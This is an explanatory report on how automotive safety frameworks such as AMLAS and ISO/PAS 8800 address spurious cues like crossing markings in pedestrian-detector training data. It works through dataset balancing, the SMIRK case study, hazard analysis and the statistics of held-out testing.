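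The requirement has to hold at each level of light and occlusion because markings can be equally common in both classes overall but not at a particular level. Suppose half of the patches in each class come from dusk and half from daylight. At dusk, 80% of the pedestrians and 20% of the other objects have markings, while in daylight these shares are reversed. Overall, markings appear in half of the patches in each class, so their correlation with class is zero. But at dusk, when people are harder to see, the presence of markings multiplies the odds that a patch shows a pedestrian by four.

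The carmaker could repair the dataset of 10,000 patches in three ways. It could collect 4,500 more patches of pedestrians away from markings and 4,500 more of objects beside markings, nearly doubling the dataset. It could discard patches until 250 remained in each cell, which would leave a tenth of the data. Or it could give each patch in the two small cells 19 times its normal weight in training. Weighting needs no new images, but 250 pedestrians would then have to represent everyone who is not at a crossing, and a large network might memorise those 250.

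The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of cues, because the carmaker has to make every combination of cues equally common in both classes. Balancing each cue separately is not enough. Markings and dropped kerbs, where the pavement slopes down to the road, could each appear with half of the pedestrians and half of the other objects. But if every pedestrian had both or neither, and every other object had exactly one, the two cues together would predict the label perfectly. With k two-valued cues there are 2^k combinations in each class. Ten cues give 1,024, so 100 patches for every combination in both classes would require 204,800 patches. Twenty cues give more than a million combinations. Adding ten two-valued cues to the road-sign example would turn its 16,856 cells into more than 17 million.

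A carmaker could compromise by balancing each cue separately and then the pairs that seem most likely to matter. Ten cues form only 45 pairs. This would leave more complicated combinations unchecked, and the carmaker would have to explain in the justification report why the model is unlikely to learn to rely on them. Networks tend to learn easier features, which supports this argument but does not prove it.

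Balancing does not help with a cue that nobody has labelled. Suppose the carmaker equalises the markings, with 2,500 patches in each of the four cells, but films many of the additional pedestrians at unmarked dropped kerbs. On unmarked streets, 2,000 of the 2,500 pedestrians are beside a dropped kerb, compared with 250 of the 2,500 other objects. The dataset meets the requirement for markings, yet a model could classify 85% of the patches from those streets correctly from the kerb alone. Without labels for kerbs, the carmaker could not measure this imbalance.

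A model can also learn spurious cues from data outside the three datasets. In the worked example by Paterson and colleagues, developers may start training from the weights of a network used earlier in an autonomous truck, because the driving scenes are similar and this saves time. If the earlier network relied on a spurious cue, the new one may inherit that reliance, even if its own development data are balanced. A carmaker that starts from an existing network would also need evidence about the older data, or would have to test the finished detector for the cue.

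### The data requirements for SMIRK

Borg and colleagues, who did not develop AMLAS, wrote a complete set of data requirements for SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system. Of the 20 requirements, seven concern relevance, seven completeness, three balance and three accuracy. The team took the descriptions of these four properties from Ashmore and his co-authors, including the emphasis on suitable distributions and combinations of features.

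The seven completeness requirements nevertheless all concern coverage. The images must include:

- the complete range of environmental factors in the ODD;
- all types of pedestrians that occur there;
- pedestrians standing still and moving at up to 15 km/h;
- upright pedestrians from every angle;
- distances from 10 to 100 metres;
- different levels of occlusion;
- the effects of identified system failures.

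Two of the three balance requirements call for fair representation by gender and age, and the third calls for both positive and negative examples. None of the 20 requirements limits correlation between the presence of a pedestrian and anything else in the image.

Borg and colleagues adapted much of this list from *Assuring the safety of machine learning for pedestrian detection at crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020). They kept its three accuracy requirements: each bounding box must contain the whole pedestrian, a box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian, and every pedestrian must have a correct label. In the completeness requirements, they replaced the word "sufficient" with more specific terms and added the items on speed and viewing angle.

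Crossing markings are hardly a concern in either study, because one detector works at crossings and the other on rural roads. A carmaker reusing these requirements for a whole town would need to add a limit on the correlation between markings and pedestrians.

SMIRK's justification report relies on a Fagan inspection, a formal review in which experts examine a document separately and then compare their findings. The team also used the overlap in findings to estimate how much work remained. If one reviewer finds 20 faults and another finds 15, with ten in common, the simplest estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so an estimated five remain. This assumes that the reviewers had a fair chance of noticing every fault, so the estimate will not include a cue that nobody thought to look for.

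### How SMIRK's simulated data could contain a cue

In simulation, the team ran each of eight human figures through the same 616 scenarios, which varied the figure's speed, direction and distance or position, for a total of 4,928. A figure's clothing therefore could not be correlated with its distance or direction across the full collection. A simulator could also equalise the share of crossing markings by running every scene with and without them.

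The team gave much less attention to objects that are not pedestrians. They ran 20 scenarios with each of five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, but only the cylinder appeared in the development data, in 0.23% of the images. Another 1.75% contained no object, and the remaining 98.02% showed a pedestrian. About 99.8% of the images with an object therefore showed a pedestrian. A detector could do very well in training by reporting anything that stood out from the road and fields. This cue would be spurious because a cone or a box would also stand out.

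The small share of images without pedestrians follows common practice. The developers of the YOLO version used in SMIRK recommend up to 10%, and COCO has about 1%. Borg and colleagues point out that the parts of each image outside the bounding boxes usually serve as the negative examples, but in SMIRK's images those parts show little besides an empty road and its surroundings. One of the team's main lessons is that synthetic data particularly limit the validity of the negative examples.

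The team divided the pedestrian figures among the three datasets, so that the verification data contained a child, a construction worker and a woman in business clothes, none of whom appeared in the development data. This split tests whether the detector can recognise unfamiliar people, but it also left the development data without any children, and only the three datasets together cover all types of pedestrians. All three use the same simulator and the same narrow range of surroundings, so a background cue could predict the label equally well in each.

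The test plan has similar limits. The team planned to report the detector's performance on the full verification set and on eight subsets, which are defined by distance, speed, occlusion, gender and whether the pedestrian is a child. None of the subsets is defined by the surroundings. "Occluded" here means that a pedestrian's box touches the edge of the image, not that an object such as a parked car partly hides the pedestrian.

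To test the whole braking system, Borg and colleagues reduced 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios to 25. They intended the 25 to include every pair of values, such as each figure with each walking direction, at least once. But six figures and five directions make 30 pairs, so 25 scenarios cannot include them all. Another 13 scenarios use simple shapes to check for ghost braking. The team repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings.

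The team set the detector's confidence threshold at 0.448 so that false positives on the 27,843 validation images would stay within the limit of 0.1% per image, or about 28 in total. They count a box as a false positive if its overlap with the true box is less than half of the area the two cover together. A badly fitting box around a real pedestrian therefore counts the same as a box around a cone, although only the second would cause ghost braking. Counting the two separately would make it easier to detect whether the model relies on the mere presence of an object.

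### A monitor for unfamiliar images

SMIRK's second safeguard is an out-of-distribution monitor, which should recognise images unlike those used in training. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image (here to 1,024 numbers) and then tries to reconstruct it. Because it learned from the training images, it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and does not brake for it.

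The monitor is of limited use against spurious cues because SMIRK runs it only after the detector has reported a pedestrian. It can therefore prevent ghost braking but cannot recover a person whom the detector has missed. It may also cause more pedestrians to be missed, because SMIRK never reverses the rejection of an object, whatever later images show. The team had to switch the monitor off for objects within 10 metres, where its results were highly unreliable.

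An image can also be unfamiliar without a cue misleading the detector. In the town, such a monitor would never examine the half-hidden person whom the detector missed on an unmarked street. It could also accept a bollard that the detector mistook for a person at a crossing, because the street, the stripes and the upright shape would all resemble the training images.

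## Evidence about the data under ISO/PAS 8800

A carmaker that follows ISO/PAS 8800 also writes requirements for its data and checks the data against them. The specification adds a safety analysis of the dataset, in which engineers look for shortcomings that could make the trained model unsafe. ISO sells the full text and publishes the introduction and table of contents for free. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises the requirements for several development phases and applies them to a road-sign detector. BSI, the British standards body, published the report, and Hawkins also co-wrote AMLAS. Two papers by engineers at the chip company Qualcomm describe the treatment of data in more detail.

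### The dataset lifecycle

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes six phases in the life of a dataset. The right-hand column applies them to the town detector.

| Phase | What engineers do | Example for the town |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Derive requirements for the data from the AI safety requirements and the ODD | Require pedestrians with and without crossing markings |
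| Design | Plan how to collect or generate the data and which metadata to record | Add a field for visible markings to each image's record |
| Implementation | Collect, prepare and label the data | Film on residential streets as well as in the centre |
| Verification | Check the data against the requirements | Count pedestrians with and without markings at each level of light |
| Validation | Check that the data serve their intended use | Train a trial detector and test it on unmarked streets |
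| Maintenance | Update the data as conditions change | Film again after the town adds or removes crossings |

The phases form a V, with requirements and design on the way down and verification and validation on the way up, so that engineers can link each check to its requirement. According to Hawkins, the lifecycle must also allow for repeated passes, because the AI safety requirements may change and new shortcomings may appear in the deployed system.

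Safety analysis accompanies the first three phases to identify "dataset insufficiencies", their root causes and their potential to cause a violation of an AI safety requirement. According to the table of contents published by ISO, this analysis takes up about six pages, more than any other part of the lifecycle, while dataset verification and dataset validation take up about a page each.

The specification also calls for traceability between dataset requirements and AI safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes these links as running in both directions. An engineer should be able to trace "find pedestrians on unmarked streets at dusk" to the requirement that puts such pedestrians in the dataset, and to trace a dataset requirement back to the safety requirement that would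 be affected if it were dropped.

### Data that can lead to an unsafe model

Under AMLAS, the data requirements have to make a safe model possible. Under ISO/PAS 8800, Hawkins reports, dataset requirements must address the insufficiencies that *can* lead to a violation of the AI safety requirements, and must specify countermeasures that prevent or mitigate them. The hypothetical dataset in which crossing markings and pedestrians had a correlation of 0.9 could pass under AMLAS, because a developer might train a safe detector on it. But it could also produce a detector that misses people on unmarked streets, so the correlation is a dataset insufficiency under ISO/PAS 8800.

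Almost every dataset would fail this test if it were applied literally, because training can go wrong even on good data. A carmaker therefore has to judge how likely a violation is and how much a countermeasure reduces that likelihood.

The result also depends on how the carmaker words the AI safety requirement. Suppose the requirement is to find 95% of all pedestrians in the town. If 60 of every 100 pedestrians are at crossings and 4 of the other 40 are half hidden, a detector that missed only those 4 would still find 96%. The correlation would not have caused a violation, so it would not count as an insufficiency.

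A separate requirement for unmarked streets would close this loophole. Abbaspour and colleagues (2026) set a similar requirement for a component that checks whether a car is on a road where its automated function may operate. The component's accuracy may differ by at most two percentage points between urban, suburban and rural roads, and between dry and wet ones. A carmaker could likewise limit the difference in the detector's performance between marked and unmarked streets. This limit would protect people on unmarked streets whatever the cause of the misses, but meeting it would not prove that the detector does not rely on the stripes.

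### Nine properties of a dataset

Engineers derive further requirements from dataset safety properties. Abbaspour and colleagues (2025) name nine: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. They explain two in detail and allow others where an application needs them.

**Completeness** means that all required data elements, including metadata, are present and that they cover the input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the data. A dataset without night images is incomplete if the car will drive at night. Requiring metadata helps address spurious cues. If the design calls for a field that records dropped kerbs and the labellers leave it empty, the dataset is incomplete, even if it contains plenty of them. However, the design will only call for that field if someone has thought of kerbs.

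**Independence** means that information does not leak between datasets through their sources or collection methods. Splitting consecutive video frames between the training and test sets violates it, as does filming both sets on the same streets in the same weather and traffic. Independence prevents some misleading test results, but it does not remove a cue that exists in many places. If the carmaker took its training images from one town centre and its test images from another, pedestrians would still cluster around the stripes in both.

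Stratified sampling, a common way of splitting data, makes this worse. As Abbaspour and colleagues describe it, the method gives the training and test sets the same proportions of labels and attributes. In the original town dataset, 92 of every 100 pedestrians are at a crossing, so the test set would have the same proportion. It would contain few pedestrians away from crossings, whom a detector that relied on stripes would be likely to miss.

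The same paper does not define **representativeness**. In statistics, a sample is usually called representative if its proportions match those of the population. Representativeness probably replaces relevance, which is not on the list. Hawkins explains relevance as the extent to which the data are representative of the vehicle's operating environment and architecture.

The table compares the two sets of properties. The pairings are approximate, since the names alone do not settle how much each property covers.

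| Concern | AMLAS | ISO/PAS 8800 list |
|---|---|---|
| The data match the vehicle and its surroundings | Relevance | Representativeness |
| The data cover the required conditions | Completeness | Completeness, including metadata |
| The data and labels are right | Accuracy | Accuracy, correctness |
| The samples have a suitable distribution | Balance | No separate property; partly representativeness |
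| Test results are not inflated by shared data | Rules for keeping three datasets separate | Independence |
| Others can check the data's origin, age and condition | Data log and validation results | Integrity, temporality, traceability, verifiability |

The change from relevance to representativeness only partly addresses spurious cues. Unlike relevance, representativeness in the statistical sense concerns proportions, so a dataset in which 92 of every 100 pedestrians are at crossings would fail if the true figure was 60. But a dataset that matched the true figure would pass, even though the correlation would still be strong enough to make the model miss pedestrians on residential streets.

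Countering this remaining correlation conflicts with representativeness, because the carmaker has to depart from the town's true proportions to make markings equally common beside pedestrians and beside other objects. It can achieve both balance and representativeness by using separate datasets. The development data would be balanced, and a test set would follow the town's true frequencies so that the carmaker could estimate how many people the detector will miss in service.

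### A British sign detector with German images

The use case by Hawkins shows how a developer might meet the specification's data requirements. It uses the same road-sign detector as the worked example by Paterson and colleagues. Hawkins applies the four AMLAS criteria of relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, though without naming AMLAS, and writes five data requirements, DR1 to DR5. The vehicle will drive in the United Kingdom, but the roughly 52,000 images, which cover 43 classes of sign, come from roads in Germany.

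| Requirement | How the use case validates it | Cue that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| **DR1:** Images represent those from the vehicle's camera | The cameras have comparable performance and identical resolution | The side of the road on which signs stand |
| **DR2:** All signs occur on UK roads | Developers removed images with irrelevant German signs | German surroundings of the remaining signs |
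| **DR3:** Each box contains the entire sign, including any obscured part | Labellers received training, and developers checked random samples | Leaves or other objects that often cover one kind of sign |
| **DR4:** Every sign has the same number of samples | Developers merged rare wildlife warnings and discarded surplus speed-limit signs | The junctions where stop signs stand |
| **DR5:** Samples represent each viable combination of conditions | Developers analysed the distribution and added synthetic images | Traces left by the image generator |

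Germany drives on the right and the United Kingdom on the left, so roadside signs usually appear on opposite sides of the image. YOLO, the type of detector in the use case, processes the whole frame and could learn to give higher scores to signs on the right. In Britain, this would lower the scores of many signs that matter to the driver. The use case mentions only images from German roads, so relying on a sign's position would also improve the detector's test results. British verification images would be a better check than mirrored German ones, because mirroring would correct the positions but reverse the lettering on stop signs.

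DR4 also shows how developers can satisfy a count without meeting the requirement as written. It requires equal numbers of each sign in the British regulations, but the merged class contains several different wildlife warnings. When developers discard surplus speed-limit signs, they could reduce a correlation by choosing which images to discard so that the remaining ones show a similar mix of surroundings to the other classes.

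Meeting DR5 would take more images than the project had. The six conditions, such as rain and glare, again have 1,728 combinations. Hawkins defines completeness for all classes, so full coverage would require

43 × 1,728 = 74,304 cells,

each with at least one image. Some combinations are not viable, perhaps strong glare in dense fog. But even an ideal distribution of 52,000 images would provide only about 1,209 per class, so complete coverage would be possible only if at least 30% of the combinations could not occur. The development set was smaller still, because the developers removed some images and set aside 20% of each class for internal testing. The table that should show the distribution of conditions contains dashes instead of counts.

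DR5 requires combinations of conditions because a weaker requirement, that each class include every level of every condition, would allow every image of a stop sign in heavy rain to come from daylight. The weaker requirement would be easy to meet, since the six conditions have 21 levels in total, which gives 43 × 21 = 903 cells to fill.

### Synthetic rain and glare

The developers used simple mathematical models to create the synthetic images of fog, and generative AI to create those of rain and glare. They then checked random samples of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy. If inspectors checked 300 images and found no faults, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the images were faulty, because if 1% were faulty, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

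However, a spurious cue can arise even if every synthetic image looks right. Generators may leave faint regularities in texture or colour that a network can detect but people do not notice. Whether these regularities become a spurious cue depends on which images the developers put through the generator.

Suppose each of the 43 classes has 1,000 images. Because the safety requirements concern stop signs, the developers use a generator to add rain to 300 images of stop signs but to only ten images of each other class, or 420 images across the other 42 classes. Stop signs then make up 300 of the 720 images with traces of the generator, or 42%, but less than 2% of the images without traces. The detector could learn to find stop signs in rain partly from these traces. Because real rain does not contain them, the detector might miss stop signs on a wet road after doing well on the synthetic images.

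Images without signs deserve the same attention. If developers add rain only to images that contain signs, traces of the generator become a cue that a sign is present, whatever its class. DR4 sets the number of samples for each sign but does not mention images without signs, although one of the safety requirements in the use case concerns false detections of stop signs.

The verification data may not reveal the problem, because Hawkins also allows synthetic images in that data when real ones are unavailable. Developers could give every class, and the images without signs, the same share of synthetic rain. They could also pass clear-weather images through the same generator without adding rain, so that the generator's traces would no longer predict anything. Real images of heavy rain are most valuable in the verification set, even if there are only a few dozen.

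### A safety analysis for crossing markings

Hawkins lists the safety analysis of the dataset among the specification's requirements. He does not carry one out in the use case, which he notes does not cover every requirement. The crossing markings in the town can illustrate what such an analysis would involve.

ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to the engineering of the whole vehicle, so those who analyse the dataset take as given that a missed pedestrian can lead to a death. The dataset still needs this analysis when the rating under ISO 26262 is low. In their 2026 paper, Abbaspour and colleagues discuss a hands-off driving function that the car wrongly offers on a road beside a motorway. Because the driver remains responsible, the malfunction analysis rates it "QM", which brings no special safety requirements. An ISO 21448 analysis of the same situation finds that severe injuries are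 possible and that further assessment is needed. A carmaker might likewise be tempted to give its pedestrian detector little scrutiny because the driver can brake.

For the town, the AI safety requirement could be:

> In each combination of street type (marked or unmarked) and light (day or dusk), the detector shall miss a pedestrian within 40 metres in no more than one frame of five, in at least 99% of five-frame sequences.

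Abbaspour and colleagues recommend several methods for finding how a dataset could violate such a requirement. One is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which experts apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a design. Another common guideword, "as well as", is particularly useful for finding spurious cues because it prompts experts to look for things that appear together.

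| Guideword | Deviation in the data | Possible effect | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less | Only 8 of 100 pedestrians are away from markings | The detector misses half-hidden people on unmarked streets | Equalise the share of markings in both classes at each level of light and occlusion |
| No | No bollards appear at crossings at dusk | The car brakes for bollards there | Film such objects at crossings at dusk |
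| Wrong | Labels omit people on unmarked streets | Training treats these people as background | Have people relabel a sample from those streets |
| As well as | Nearly all pedestrians added from unmarked streets stand beside dropped kerbs | The kerb replaces the stripes as a cue | Record kerbs and film people elsewhere along the street |

The "wrong" row is especially relevant when carmakers use automatic labelling. The 2025 paper describes pipelines in which one model labels the images and another checks the labels. If the labelling model learned from town-centre images, it could miss the same people the detector overlooks. Tests that use its labels would then not reveal the fault, because an unlabelled person does not count as missed.

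Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to the conditions that must coincide for it to happen. In the town, a collision happens when a pedestrian is away from a crossing, is hard to see, and goes undetected because there are no stripes, and the driver does not brake. Suppose the car encounters 10,000 pedestrians, 4,000 of them away from a crossing, and 200 of those (5%) are half hidden at dusk. If the detector misses 60 of the 200 (30%) throughout the approach, but would miss only 10 (5%) if it ignored the stripes, reliance on stripes accounts for 50 misses. If drivers brake in nine of ten such cases, five collisions remain.

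A representative dataset can supply the figures of 4,000 and 5%. The difference between 30% and 5% depends on the trained detector. The carmaker can learn it only by testing the detector with and without markings, and until then the most important value in the fault tree is a guess.

Engineers can also analyse the process that produced the data. They can use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to find what could go wrong at each step, or system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find unsafe decisions and interactions. In the town, the cause may be how the carmaker plans its drives. Abbaspour and colleagues describe collection policies that minimise the distance driven while covering as many required conditions as possible. If the list of conditions includes pedestrians but not pedestrians away from crossings, such a policy will send the camera car to the town centre. Their pipeline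 can filter recordings using OpenStreetMap, a public map, and a carmaker could use the same filter to find streets without crossings.

HAZOP depends on expert judgement, and FMEA can overlook interactions between failures, such as two cues that look harmless separately but together predict the label. The analysis is therefore much better at dealing with a cue the carmaker has already named, such as crossing markings, than at discovering a new one, such as the light under street lamps.

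### Evidence for the absence of unintended functionality

A finding about the data does not establish what the detector has learned. Hawkins reports that ISO/PAS 8800 requires the verification of an AI system to provide evidence that the system conforms to its AI safety requirements, and also evidence of "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". A claim that the detector does not rely on spurious cues fits naturally under the second requirement, because a detector that reports a person in response to stripes and a bollard has an unintended function.

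Reviewers of conventional software can look for code that serves no requirement, but a neural network has no separate code for crossing markings. Its response to stripes is spread over parameters that also help it recognise legs and heads. Abbaspour and colleagues list unpredictable errors caused by spurious correlations among the challenges of verification and validation, along with the limits of measures of how much of a network's structure a test has exercised. A test suite could activate every unit in the network without including any images of pedestrians away from crossing markings.

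The verification in the use case focuses on whether the model meets its requirements. The developers measure mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false detections and how well the boxes fit. The selected model meets the required score of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. This is useful evidence about fog if the artificial haze resembles it. But the stop signs in haze are still at junctions, so the result does not show whether the detector relies on the junction to recognise the sign. The use case describes no test for unintended functionality.

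A carmaker can make this duty testable by setting a limit on reliance for each named cue, such as 1 in 1,000 lost detections for crossing markings. Such a limit provides the pass and fail criteria that each test case must have. Hawkins also lists the recommended ways to derive test cases, including analysing requirements, dividing inputs into equivalence classes, testing boundary values and guessing errors from experience.

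Some of these methods are better suited to checking the amount of data than to checking for spurious cues. Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate boundary values with a requirement for at least 10,000 annotated images, which a dataset of 10,000 passes and one of 9,999 fails. Neither result shows where the pedestrians are standing. Equivalence classes could separate marked from unmarked streets, but the method assumes that the system responds the same way to all members of a class, and a detector may respond differently to fresh, worn and half-covered stripes. Error guessing is the most suitable method for checking cues. The 2025 paper gives the example of a detector that mistakes shadows for obstacles, which engineers would test with synthetic scenes and recordings known to be difficult.

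The word "absence" would also cover cues that nobody has guessed, which brings the duty close to the claim of no reliance on any spurious cue. The word "confidence" weakens the duty but doesn't set how much confidence is enough. ISO's August 2024 draft lists "Verifying feature selection" and "Attention or saliency maps" in an annex on development measures. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that contributed to an output, so they might reveal an unexpected cue. The annex is informative, meaning that it offers guidance and doesn't require either technique.

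### Coverage of neural networks and the coming revision

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) compare how standards address five weaknesses of deep neural networks: lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. They regard ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, and credit it with directly addressing robustness, generalisation and explainability. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not explicitly mention deep neural networks. Pavlitska et al. conclude that the existing standards together do not fully cover the five weaknesses.

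This assessment is brief, with a table and a short commentary instead of a clause-by-clause comparison. The gap is also partly deliberate, since ISO states in the scope that the specification covers the principles of well-understood kinds of machine learning and does not focus on the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

Of the five weaknesses, a lack of generalisation comes closest to reliance on spurious cues, which is not itself on the list. Pavlitska and colleagues associate this weakness with rare, novel or adversarial conditions, and suggest measures such as data augmentation and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. An unmarked residential street is neither rare nor novel, so detecting unfamiliar inputs would do little for the people the detector misses there. They also distinguish weaknesses that come from data or training from those inherent in the technology,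 such as a lack of causal reasoning. The town detector has both kinds, so better data would reduce its reliance on stripes but would not enable it to reason about why people stand near them.

The specification may soon change. On 10 February 2026, ISO moved it to stage 90.92, which normally means a document is to be revised. A separate proposal, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, would have contained general requirements, and its scope statement begins with the same words as the existing specification's. It reached stage 00.98, which normally means a proposal has been abandoned, on 16 March 2026. ISO's catalogue still listed the first edition as the published one in June 2026, but since that may change, a carmaker should record which edition its safety case follows.

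## Evidence from held-out tests and road operation

Checks on the data cannot establish what a detector has learned, so the carmaker also has to test the trained model. In a held-out test, developers run the model on images they kept out of training and count its errors. Once the car is on sale, the detector encounters many more pedestrians in road operation. Results from both sources show how often the detector fails, but whether they reveal that it relies on crossing markings depends on where the images come from and what the carmaker records about them.

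### Why a similar test set rewards the same cue

In the hypothetical dataset of 10,000 patches, a rule based only on stripes was right 95% of the time. If the carmaker sets aside 1,000 of these patches at random for testing, the rule will be right on about 950 of them. A detector that classified 93% of the patches correctly from the figure alone would be safer on residential streets, but choosing by test score would favour the stripe rule.

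*Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that a model can be the best possible one for its training distribution, and nearly perfect on new data from it, yet fail on data from another distribution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat an ordinary held-out test as a guarantee of average performance on future data from the same distribution. For the town detector, the same distribution means streets like those in the centre.

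A model can also depend on a feature that did not distinguish the classes in training. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that was trained only on people with black hair and was less confident about people with grey hair. A carmaker's model trained only on summer footage might likewise be less confident about pedestrians in winter coats, and a test set from the same summer would not reveal the problem.

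### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure "underspecified" if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. To test for this, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the network's starting values. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the ordinary test did not predict its score on the pixelated one.

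Copies with similar average scores could also behave differently on individual images. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, the copies' overall scores were almost as close together as on the ordinary test, but two copies gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

In the case of the half-hidden person at dusk, a detector needs the stripes to get the best score on the carmaker's images. But a clearly visible person is easy to recognise with or without them, so two detectors trained with different seeds could rely on stripes to different degrees and still get the same test score. Evidence from one would not automatically apply to the other.

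The 2020 experiments used image classifiers, medical models and language models, not road-user detectors. Other researchers soon reported that models that were more accurate on the original data also tended to be more accurate in a new setting. Some took this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations were rare in practice.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averaging can produce a positive correlation between models' accuracy on the original data and their accuracy on data from a new setting. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and searched the new data for subsets in which the correlation was negative. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 across all 71,433 images but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000. The largest subsets with a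 clearly negative correlation made up between 6% and about 75% of the new data, depending on the dataset.

A search through so many images might find such subsets by chance, so the team checked them with models not used in the search. Accuracy on the most often misclassified images had almost no relation to original accuracy, so the subsets were not simply the hardest images. Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes a member of the team as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The measured negative correlation supports only the weaker claim that better models tend to do worse on the subset. None of the datasets shows road traffic, but the result weakens any argument that a detector must rely less on spurious cues because its overall score has improved.

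### The same detector on two mixes of streets

Suppose the town detector misses 1% of pedestrians at crossings and 20% of those elsewhere. In the test set, 95% of pedestrians are at a crossing, compared with 60% on the road.

| Pedestrians | Miss rate | In the test | Missed in the test | On the road | Missed on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At crossings | 1% | 9,500 | 95 | 6,000 | 60 |
| Elsewhere | 20% | 500 | 100 | 4,000 | 800 |
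| **Total** | | **10,000** | **195 (1.95%)** | **10,000** | **860 (8.6%)** |

The overall miss rate is more than four times as high on the road, although the detector is the same. If q is the share of pedestrians who are away from crossings,

overall miss rate = 1% + 19% × q

Reporting the two groups separately exposes the problem before the car goes on sale and lets the carmaker calculate the total for any mix of streets. But someone must have recorded whether each pedestrian was at a crossing. Otherwise, the carmaker has only the 1.95% figure.

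Looking through the failures can help engineers find a cue nobody has labelled. People away from crossings make up 5% of the pedestrians in the test but 51% of those the detector missed, so an engineer who examined all 195 misses might notice how few show crossing stripes. A cue such as the light under street lamps would be harder to spot.

Small groups limit what such a breakdown can establish. If 25 of the 500 people away from crossings are half hidden at dusk and the detector misses five of them, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 7% to 41%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports this problem in an experiment with very small minority groups. Selecting the model with the best average accuracy across groups on the validation data would have given 76.6% on the test data, while another model reached 81.1%.

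Determining whether the stripes cause the difference between the groups would require paired scenes that differ only in the markings. But the 20% matters for the risk to pedestrians regardless of its cause.

### What a test without failures can support

Suppose the detector finds every pedestrian in a test. The miss rate could still be above zero, because a detector with a low rate will sometimes get through a test without a failure. If the true rate is p and the n trials are independent,

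probability of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector misses each pedestrian independently with probability p, the chance that it misses none of n pedestrians is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n for large n. At any higher miss rate, a test without misses would happen less than 5% of the time, so a test without misses supports a miss rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence. To support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, the carmaker needs to test the detector on about 3,000 pedestrians without a miss. If the detector misses one, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the test would need more than 4,700 pedestrians.

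Video frames break the assumption of independence. At ten frames a second, the carmaker could collect 3,000 frames in five minutes by filming 30 pedestrians for ten seconds each. If the detector either found or missed each person throughout, the test would contain only 30 independent trials, and the bound would be about 10% instead of 0.1%. Real frames usually fall between full dependence and independence. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two frames of the same person, the 3,000 frames would be equivalent to about 59 independent ones, and the bound would be roughly 5%. Counting each encounter as one trial avoids most of this problem, although people on the same street in the same weather still have much in common. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) accounts for such similarities by treating each whole drive as one unit when calculating the uncertainty of its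 results.

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. In a test of 3,000 pedestrians with the 95/5 mix, only 150 are away from crossings, so a test with no misses supports an upper bound of only 2% on the miss rate for that group. If the model missed 2% of pedestrians away from crossings and none at crossings, its overall miss rate on the road would be 0.8%, while the carmaker would have reported a bound of 0.1%.

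Retraining restarts the count, because the new model may have different weaknesses even if only the seed changed. The carmaker can run the new model on recordings of old encounters, provided it has not used them for training. The bound also assumes the labels are complete.

### When the measured rate already includes the harm

A safety case can reasonably give more weight to the detector's miss rate than to the cues behind its misses. If the test encounters are a random sample of those the car will have in operation, the measured rate includes misses caused by spurious cues in their proper proportion, whether the cue is a dropped kerb, a street lamp or something nobody has thought of. The carmaker could then support the claim that any remaining reliance on such cues causes no unacceptable risk, without first finding out what the detector relies on.

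Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, construct part of a safety case in this way for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. They multiply a miss rate of 0.23 per image by the chance that an image shows such a vehicle, 0.0022, and assume that every miss leads to a crash. This gives about 0.0005 crashes per image, or one every three to four minutes at ten images a second. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since a crash in their scenario requires 14 missed frames. The calculation would be the same whether fog or a spurious cue had caused the misses.

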